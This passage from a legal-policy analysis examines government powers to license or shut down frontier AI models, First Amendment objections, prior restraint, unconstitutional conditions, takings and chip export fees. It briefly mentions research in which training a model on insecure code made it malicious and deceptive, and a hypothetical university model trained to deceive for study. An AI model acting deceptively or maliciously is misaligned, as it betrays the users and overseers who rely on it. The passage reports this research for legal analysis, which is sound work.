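In November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California the power to shut down an AI system that poses an imminent danger if its developer cannot or will not contain it. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass the proposal before he left office. If they did, California could order the shutdown of a model that had satisfied federal officials. Developers fairly complain that fifty such state powers would be unmanageable. A power held by one state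 with a large share of the industry would be a smaller problem, and could be useful if federal officials failed to act.

### European and British powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A developer that ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

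The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it is not a licensing system. A developer must notify the Commission if its model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Commission can also talk to a developer first, accept its promises and make them binding by formal decision. The result resembles the June bargain between Anthropic and Lutnick but has a firmer legal basis. A developer would know exactly which promises it had to keep, and the Commission would have to follow the Act's procedures to punish a breach.

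If a developer had published a model's weights, the Commission could make the developer remove its own copies and could perhaps stop European companies from selling services based on the model, but a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* proposed that a regulator be able to delay or suspend dangerous systems, but this was still only a committee's recommendation. The power to delay is more useful than the power to suspend because it could be used before a developer publishes a model's weights. But the regulator would need to know about the release in advance. The committee's separate recommendation on access for evaluators would help with that, at least for developers that want to sell in Britain.

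### Prospects in Congress

Every bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. This includes the July version of FRONTIER, which the House sent to two committees, and the MONITOR Act, which would be only a month old. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but they would have to start the process over.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This makes it much easier to hold hearings and pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need the support of at least four Republicans.

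They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need Republican votes even if every Democrat supported the bill. Trump has resisted binding rules and encouraged companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has a better chance than one without, which favours SAFE or a renewed agreement between Trahan and Obernolte over MONITOR.

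A narrow emergency stop power might win more votes than a licence, because it would leave developers alone until something went badly wrong. It could also take effect sooner. The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately but delay most other measures for 18 months. If Trump signed it on March 1, 2027, most of its duties on developers would begin in September 2028.

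## The free speech objection

Any federal law that required approval before a developer released a model would almost certainly face a challenge under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so Anthropic can refuse a customer, or ask a partner to keep a finding quiet, without raising a constitutional question. A statute that imposed the same terms would raise one. A developer or a user could argue:

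1. A model's weights, its outputs or a person's use of it are speech.
2. A licence to release or use the model restrains that speech in advance.
3. Courts presume that advance restraints on speech are void.
4. So the licence and its conditions fall.

How strong the free speech objection is depends on what the government is trying to control. A rule about what a program may do to a hospital's network is much easier to defend than a rule about what a person may publish.

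### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and treated posting a program online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to explain and test their ideas. But the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore not a precedent, although people often cite it as establishing that code is speech.

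Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court thought a program's function mattered only when a judge asks whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

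In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a ban on distributing a program that decrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley had posted. The court held that even object code can be speech when one programmer shares it with another. But it upheld the ban, because Congress had aimed it at what the program did to a DVD, not at what a reader might learn from the code.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit took a narrower view. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey makes it a crime to send such files to residents who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. The court wrote, in an opinion reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), that First Amendment coverage of code "cannot be assumed" because code is inherently functional. Judges must consider the kind of code, how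 people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. The company lost because its complaint did not explain these things. The court also rejected the comparison between code and music because a score has no purely functional use.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, because the court accepted that some code is protected. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to adopt the *Junger* approach instead. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25. By December 2 the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

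### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms as text and discuss them with one another, whereas nobody discusses billions of weights one by one, and the weights convey instructions to a machine rather than ideas to a person. Mark, who did most of the work, presents the analysis as a starting point.

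Their conclusion is probably right for most releases, but one of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They compare weights to object code and wrongly say that the *Bernstein* panel denied object code protection. The panel said in a footnote that it expressed no view on object code, as the Third Circuit pointed out, and the *Corley* court protected object code when programmers use it to communicate with each other.

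The Third Circuit's questions are more helpful. If a clinic downloads weights to run an appointment system, nobody at the clinic reads them, and the release looks like the delivery of a machine. If a university trains a small model to deceive and publishes the weights so that other laboratories can study how the deception works, the weights are part of a scientific exchange. The university has a much better free speech claim than a company that publishes weights to win customers, although the files might be equally dangerous.

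Even if weights are not speech, a law that singles them out might still burden speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper, which are not speech either, because it fell on the press alone. A developer could argue that a language model is likewise a tool for producing text. The comparison is fair for a rule that would stop people from writing, but less so for one that applies only to models that can break into computer networks.

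### Are outputs speech?

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model answers a question. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer did not choose the answer and may disagree with it. The user asked for the answer without knowing what it would be, and is no more its speaker than someone who asks a librarian a question is the speaker of the librarian's reply. Salib accepts that people can still have rights connected with the output, for example as readers, but thinks these should receive less protection than a speaker's own words.

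Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson took the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that developers shape what their models will and will not say, and that users speak with a model's help and have a right to read what it produces. Elsewhere, Lemley and Henderson doubt that developers can enforce most of their licence terms, so in their view neither developers nor the state can freely control what people do with a model.

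Mark and Scher fall between these positions. They think courts will treat a model as a tool through which people speak, not as a speaker. A volunteer who asks Claude for a campaign leaflet, corrects it and hands it out is speaking, no matter who drafted the sentences. They add that what a tool produces can still be its user's speech even if the tool is unpredictable. This is a reasonable reply to Salib when the user reads the text and adopts it.

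Salib's argument is stronger for answers that nobody adopts, but these answers often have readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted their mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign authors had rights. A student who asks a model about vaccine safety is in a similar position to those Americans.

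In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered a related question in a suit by a mother who blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide. Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the Supreme Court has never addressed the issue.

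The right to receive information is the best basis for the free speech objection, because it does not require anyone to decide whether a model can speak. But it doesn't cover everything a model produces. If an AI agent sends a command that shuts down a water pump, no person reads it, so there is neither a speaker nor a listener. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit said that a programmer's communication to a computer is never protected, and agents increasingly communicate with computers in this way.

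### Licensing as prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The classic example is a court order against publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

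The government has occasionally obtained court orders blocking publication. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court reviewed the order, so it is weak precedent for suppressing AI research. The dangers of AI research are also harder to demonstrate than those of a hydrogen bomb.

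Licensing is a different form of prior restraint, and courts allow it under some circumstances. The leading case concerns Ronald Freedman, who showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, because a cinema that disagreed with the censors could face a long wait for a court's decision. A lawful system would require:

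- the censor to grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period;
- the censor to prove that the film was unprotected; and
- the court to decide promptly.

So the presumption against prior restraints does not defeat every licence. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court illustrated what "short" means by reading a customs law on obscene imports as requiring officials to go to court within 14 days and the court to finish within another 60.

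These limits would be a problem for some bills in Congress if courts treated the release of a model as speech. For example, if the reviewing agency could refuse permission under the American AI Security Act, a developer could wait 60 days for a decision that no judge had reviewed. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best, because it requires a judge's approval before any suspension. A power to stop a model after release would need similar safeguards, since an order to switch it off also blocks its future answers.

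The safeguards are less demanding when officials do not judge content. Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, whatever the event was about. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that the city did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit. The city still needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to have a judge review a refusal. A licence that depended only on whether a developer had protected its weights from theft might be treated the same way.

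### The level of scrutiny

Much therefore depends on whether a rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what the speech says. Courts use several tests, three of which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain in connection with AI:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
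| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules | The rule serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| *Central Hudson* | Rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Duties to publish plain facts about a product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

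A ban on explaining how viruses spread would be content-based, while a rule that every developer must keep the ability to shut its model down would be content-neutral. A safety test is harder to classify because an examiner usually reads the model's output. If a model fails because it gives instructions for making a biological weapon, the regulator has objected to the content of that output.

Developers could add that a narrow safety requirement may change what a model says about other things. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Safety training can also affect a model's apparent political views. These side effects are a good reason to check for them, but they don't make every safety test a form of censorship, since regulating almost any publisher's equipment has some effect on what the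 publisher prints.

A content-based rule could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as bringing disputes to international bodies. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the decision would help a regulator trying to stop a model from assisting with biological weapons, but they think courts may find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract. The comparison has a weakness even for biological weapons, because the ban in *Holder* applied only to work coordinated with named groups, whereas a licence for models would affect millions of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

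### What the TikTok case adds

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on national security and a digital service. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut out of the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because one of Congress's reasons, that China could obtain sensitive data about Americans, had nothing to do with content. The Court deferred to the government's prediction that this might happen, although China was not known to have used TikTok's data that way.

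The case therefore helps a government that restricts a model because of what the model could do to a power station's computers, even if no attack has happened yet. It gives much less support to restrictions on the views in a model's output. Congress had also worried that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, but the Court did not rely on that concern, because it thought Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone.

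The TikTok law also had features that an order to one developer may lack. Congress passed it after hearings and classified briefings, gave the owner 270 days to sell, and provided for review by an appeals court. Judges would have less reason to defer to an official who offered no evidence. The Supreme Court also stressed that its ruling on the TikTok law was narrow.

### Speech and the June order

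The export order on Anthropic's models had none of *Freedman*'s safeguards. The letter of June 12 gave no standard for granting a licence, no deadline and no provision for judicial review. If access to Fable was protected speech, the order was probably unconstitutional.

But Legion's lawsuit seems to have relied on statutes instead. MLex's summary of the complaint does not mention the First Amendment. The lawsuit raised free speech only indirectly, through its claim about informational materials. Harvard Law Review points out that the protection for such materials and the export rules' exception for widely available software both reflect First Amendment values of free access to information. Such a statutory argument is attractive because a judge could accept it without ruling on whether code or outputs are speech.

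Legion was also not an ideal plaintiff for a speech claim. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company complained that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained", which is a business loss. Its Canadian developers worked in Canada, and foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights. That limit would also apply to Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access.

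An American lawyer who used Fable to research and draft a brief would have had a better claim. The government would reply that its order did not restrict citizens and that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everybody. That reply is weak if officials knew that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. *Lamont* also suggests that the government may not stop Americans from receiving information merely because it directs the restriction at foreigners. She would still have to persuade the judge that the order restricted information rather than a cyber capability, and the government could cite *TikTok* against her.

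### When a request becomes coercion

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a government request, not an order. The Supreme Court considered informal government pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. According to the NRA, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress someone else's speech.

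Judges consider an official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. The Commerce Department clearly had power over OpenAI, since it had just used the same power against Anthropic. There is no public evidence that anyone mentioned consequences, but the June order had already made them clear.

It would be harder to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. Vullo allegedly acted because she disliked the NRA's support for guns, whereas the officials who dealt with OpenAI seem to have been concerned about cyberattacks. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) may be more useful. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the Court treated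 the lists as an informal system of prior restraint without the necessary safeguards.

OpenAI is unlikely to sue the government over a request it has granted, so a customer would probably have to sue instead. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. A hospital that was refused GPT-5.6 in June could more easily show that the government caused the refusal, since OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for the change. The speech claim would be much stronger if officials chose the early users by their politics.

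### Duties to publish

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not say that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require such advertisements to disclose that fact. Courts later used the decision to uphold many factual disclosure requirements, including cigarette warnings.

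*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made such duties less secure. California required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Since then, the Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation. It has also rejected cancer warnings about chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute.

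The main AI case concerns California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers whose generative models are available in the state to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over the law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

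On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the disclosures help the public decide whether to use a developer's model, so the law probably concerns commercial speech (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he doubted that *Zauderer* extends so far beyond misleading advertisements, and applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He thought it too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note.

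The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so Bernal's ruling is still the latest.

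Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for the company on appeal could undo disclosure laws beyond those on training data, including some already in force. Not all free speech advocates side with the company. The brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

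Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than opinions on a disputed subject. "State how many times the model completed the test attack" is much safer than "explain whether the model threatens democracy". The drawback is that the most important information about a new model may be a judgement about a risk that experts dispute. A legislature could partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to send such judgements to a regulator and publish only the facts behind them. That would still compel speech, but the government would not make a company take a position in public.

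### Testing U, W and P

The hypothetical licence limits advanced cyber functions to vetted defenders (U) and guarantees access for hospitals and utilities (W). It also requires the developer to publish a safety summary but withhold details of new software flaws for 45 days (P).

W is the safest of these conditions because it governs whom a developer serves rather than what its model must output. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made universities give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funds, partly because the universities remained free to criticise the military. A developer required to sell a model to a hospital would likewise remain free to criticise hospitals. Listing a price only discloses a plain commercial fact. A useful version of W would guarantee particular functions, however, and this would increase the risk because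 a developer might have to retrain a model to answer questions that the developer had chosen to refuse.

U would probably survive if Congress limited it to functions that act on computers, such as running an attack or producing working exploit code. *Corley* would then support intermediate scrutiny, and *TikTok* would support deference on the danger. But "advanced cyber functions" could also include explaining how a famous attack worked. A journalist would have a good claim to receive that explanation, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to a rule that withheld it. U is also vulnerable where it stops a university from publishing weights for study. Clear definitions, a short deadline for vetting decisions and a quick appeal to a judge would remove much of the difficulty.

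P's duty to publish a summary of safety tests is reasonably secure against a free speech challenge if the summary consists of methods and results. Its 45-day ban on disclosure is the weakest part of the licence. A developer's engineer who writes "this program accepts any password longer than 256 characters" is telling other people a fact, and that is speech whether or not model weights or outputs are. P forbids the sentence because of its content, before anyone publishes it, and without a judge's approval.

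In 2008, for example, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to give a conference talk about flaws in the Boston transit system's fare cards. The transit authority obtained a temporary court order against the talk, although the organisers had already given attendees the slides. Ten days later, another judge let the order lapse. He held that the computer-fraud law the authority relied on probably did not cover a lecture, so he did not have to decide the constitutional question.

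Some flaws might justify a delay even under the Pentagon Papers test. If a single message could disable the ventilators in a thousand hospitals and the manufacturer needed four days to fix them, a judge could well find the danger direct, immediate and irreparable. Most flaws are far less dangerous, but P covers them all. The government might argue that the developer agreed to stay silent in return for its licence, but that leaves open whether the government can demand such a bargain. A safer rule would delay only working exploit code and allow a general warning at once. To suppress more than that, officials would have to go to court within days and prove the danger of the particular flaw.

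## Surrendered rights, property and fair procedure

Condition P, which requires silence in return for a licence, raises the wider question of whether Congress may make a licence depend on giving up a right. If Congress may ban a dangerous model, allowing it on conditions seems harmless, because a developer that rejects the conditions is no worse off than under a ban. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, reasoned this way in 1892 about a policeman who had lost his job over political activity. Holmes wrote that the man might have a right to talk politics but had no right to be a policeman.

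Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, American courts no longer accept as a general rule that the government may demand the surrender of a right in return for a benefit it could refuse. Companies need so many permissions that a government free to set any terms could use them to obtain what the Constitution forbids it to order. It could, for instance, license a model only if the developer stopped criticising the Pentagon. Courts still allow some conditions of this kind, and the test they apply depends on which right the licensee gives up.

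### Speech outside the licensed activity

In 2003 Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups objected because they needed the trust of the sex workers they worked with. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck the condition down. The government can choose what it pays for, so it could refuse to fund the promotion of prostitution. But this condition made each group profess a belief as its own, which also affected what it could say in work funded by other money.

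A licence gives permission rather than money, but a court could similarly distinguish conditions that concern the licensed activity from those that don't. A duty to report how a licensed model performs in safety tests concerns that activity, but a duty to support the administration's AI policy in public does not.

P's 45-day silence is only partly connected to the licence, because it covers every newly found flaw, including one that an engineer notices while reading another company's code without using the model. A term limited to flaws found by the licensed model would be much more closely connected to the licence, but it would still restrict speech and need the safeguards that apply to prior restraints.

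The government might cite *Snepp*, in which a CIA officer had to honour his promise to submit his writing for review before publication. But Snepp made that promise to get a job with access to the government's secrets, whereas a developer under P receives only permission to sell its own product.

### Permits to build

The Supreme Court has developed more exact tests for property. The Nollans wanted to replace a bungalow on a California beach with a larger house. The state's coastal commission said the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, and would give them a permit only if they let the public walk along their part of the beach. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Court accepted that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the view, or required a viewing spot. But it rejected the condition because letting people walk along the beach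 did nothing for the view from the road. A condition must have an "essential nexus", or real connection, with the harm that would justify refusal.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in return for a permit. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her shop, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land, partly for flood control and partly for a cycle path. Both demands were connected to the project, since a bigger shop would increase rainwater runoff and traffic. But the city had said only that the path could offset some of the traffic. The Court required "rough proportionality", meaning that the city had to show its demand was related in extent to the project's effects, though it did not need a precise calculation.

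Governments then argued that these tests did not apply to some of their demands. A Florida agency refused Coy Koontz a permit because he would not pay for work on public wetlands miles away. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that the tests cover demands for money, even when the owner refuses and the agency denies the permit. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man had paid a $23,420 traffic fee to put a prefabricated house on his land. The county argued that the tests did not apply because its legislators had set the fee for everyone. The Court unanimously disagreed, but it left open whether a fee for a whole class of properties must be tailored as closely as a demand on one owner.

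That open question would matter for an AI statute, which would probably set the same conditions for all developers. A bigger uncertainty is whether the tests apply to AI licences at all. The tests come from the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. So they apply only when the government demands something it would have to pay for if it took it outright. A duty to keep a shutdown switch takes no property, so it would not have to be proportionate under *Dolan*.

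The Court also designed the tests for land, where owners are vulnerable because a building permit is often worth far more than the land an official demands in return. In 1999 it said it had not extended rough proportionality beyond such demands. But in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about union organisers' access to farms, it remarked that safety inspections required for a permit, licence or registration would usually pass both tests, which implies that the tests apply to licences in general. No licence was at issue, however, so lower courts do not have to follow the remark.

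The idea of connection is common enough that a court might use it even without the land cases. Just Security's *The AI Action Plan and Federalism* explains that the conditions Congress attaches to grants for states must be clear, related to the programme and not coercive.

### Pesticides and raisins

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data when it applied to register pesticides. By law, the agency could use such data to assess competitors' later applications and could publish some of it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law are property under the Takings Clause.

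Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From October 1978 the law specified what the agency could use and disclose, so Monsanto could no longer expect more secrecy than that. It knew the conditions and received the commercial benefit of registration in exchange, and the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. This test is much easier for the government to meet than rough proportionality.

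In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year and 30% in the next, to keep prices up. The government compared this with Monsanto's bargain, since growers gave up some raisins and could sell the rest. The Court rejected the comparison because selling produce is an ordinary use of property, not a special benefit like a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege* quotes the passage.

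The growers accepted that a ban on selling raisins would not have been a taking, as The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Decision Makes It Harder for Government to Take Personal Property* notes. The Court agreed that a limit on production might cost a grower as much as having the raisins taken. It still treated the two differently, because the Constitution restricts the means a government uses as well as its ends.

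A model that only summarises contracts is more like raisins, because its developer needs no licence today and Congress could hardly turn ordinary trade into a special benefit just by passing a licensing law. A model that can break into hospital networks is more like a pesticide, because the ability that makes it valuable also makes it dangerous. A licensing law would therefore be on safer legal ground if it covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests, rather than every model that cost more than a set amount to train.

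A product's danger may not be enough to justify making its seller surrender property rights. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies submit the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. The lead opinion saw no special benefit in being allowed to sell a lawful product, although cigarettes are harmful. A state that required AI developers to reveal their training methods would face the same objection.

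Monsanto's claim about the years from 1972 to 1978 is also relevant to secrets that developers share voluntarily. If a federal agency promised Anthropic confidentiality, received the results of its unpublished security research, and passed them to a competitor, the company would have a good argument that the government owed it compensation.

### Forced supply and access to weights

Under the Takings Clause, the government may take property for public use if it pays the owner. A developer that won a takings case might therefore receive money and still have to supply its model.

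Condition W, which guarantees hospitals and utilities access at a listed price, would usually not be a taking, because the developer keeps its model on its own servers and the hospital pays. Governments have long regulated businesses this way. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a cap on what grain warehouses could charge. A price too low to give the developer a reasonable return would be harder to defend.

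*Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926) supports the developer. California would let a company that hauled citrus fruit under a private contract use the state's highways only if it took on the duties of a carrier open to everyone, and the Supreme Court struck down that condition. But the Court decided the case when judges protected freedom of contract far more than they do now. As Mark and Scher explain, a limit on that freedom today needs only a rational relation to a legitimate government interest. *Frost* would probably not defeat a modest version of W.

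Handing over weights is more serious. Suppose a developer keeps neglecting rural hospitals, and the regulator orders it to give a copy of the model to a hosting company that will serve those hospitals. Secret weights are probably trade secrets, and so property under *Monsanto*. Unlike a raisin grower who has to give up raisins, the developer would still have its own copy. But a trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others out, and the order would remove some of that control. A thief could also steal the file from the host, which would end the secret.

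*Horne*'s strict rule does not automatically apply, because *Horne* concerned physical goods and *Monsanto* used a more flexible inquiry for information. A court might well still find a taking. A royalty could then serve as the compensation if it was close to what a willing licensee would pay. India set Bayer's royalty at 7% of Natco's sales of a drug, which Natco sold for a small fraction of Bayer's price. That royalty would be a poor guide to the market value of a frontier model's weights.

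Inspecting a model's weights on the developer's premises interferes with its property much less than requiring it to hand them over. The US Supreme Court's remark about safety inspections in *Cedar Point* supports making such visits a condition of a licence, provided that inspectors look only at what they need and keep what they see confidential.

Anthropic's June promise to set aside computing power for research with the government is harder to classify. Computing time is valuable, and under *Koontz* Commerce could not avoid the land tests merely by asking for it instead of taking it. A court applying those tests would ask how the research reduced the risk behind the export order and why it needed that much computing. But Anthropic presented the promise as its own offer, so it would struggle to argue that Commerce had demanded it.

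### Fifteen per cent for a chip licence

The government can also ask for payment. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In August it agreed to license sales by Nvidia and its rival AMD in return for 15% of the revenue. No regulation set out the terms. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of payment, according to Fortune (2025). The White House spokesperson said the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality, according to Tom's Hardware.

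The 15% would have raised very little. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under those licences by early 2026, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

The administration then moved to a larger and more formal charge. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes how this works:

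1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips.
2. A Commerce rule of January 2026 requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they can go to China.
3. When they enter the country for the test, they incur a 25% import tariff.
4. Chips for most uses inside the United States are exempt from that tariff.

Despite Commerce's many approvals, few chips moved at first. In July a Commerce official called the quantity that had reached China "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On December 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had asked for a rate of 50%, Huang had suggested 15% and Trump had decided on 25%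 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

Under the export statute, "no fee may be charged in connection with" a licence application, which seems to rule out the 15%. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority would be "murky" even if the payments were side deals. The government can argue that the 25% is a tariff under a different law, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. That argument has some support, because in 1976 the Supreme Court read that law as allowing licence fees on imports. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, replies that the government has only changed where it collects the fee.

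Dong is probably right about the tariff's purpose. Officials require the chips to enter the country and then tax them for entering, which makes little sense if the aim is to reduce imports. Huang's testimony also helps critics, since a tariff meant to protect the chip supply is unlikely to begin as an opening bid to an exporter. But no court seems to have interpreted the ban on fees, and a judge could accept the tariff's stated purpose because it might also apply to some chips for domestic use.

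The Constitution separately forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. Congress could repeal the statutory ban on fees, but it could not authorise an export tax. The Supreme Court has applied this clause to taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports. The newer arrangement may be more vulnerable under the clause than the old one, because H200s leave from the United States, whereas H20s went to China from Taiwan.

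The government can charge an exporter for a service it provides, but the charge has to match the service. If government testing of an AI model cost $2 million, a $2 million fee would be easy to defend. A 15% charge on a model that earned $10 billion abroad would raise $1.5 billion, an amount unrelated to the cost of testing. The charge would also fail the *Nollan* test, if that test applied, because giving the Treasury a share of the revenue does not make a dangerous export safer.

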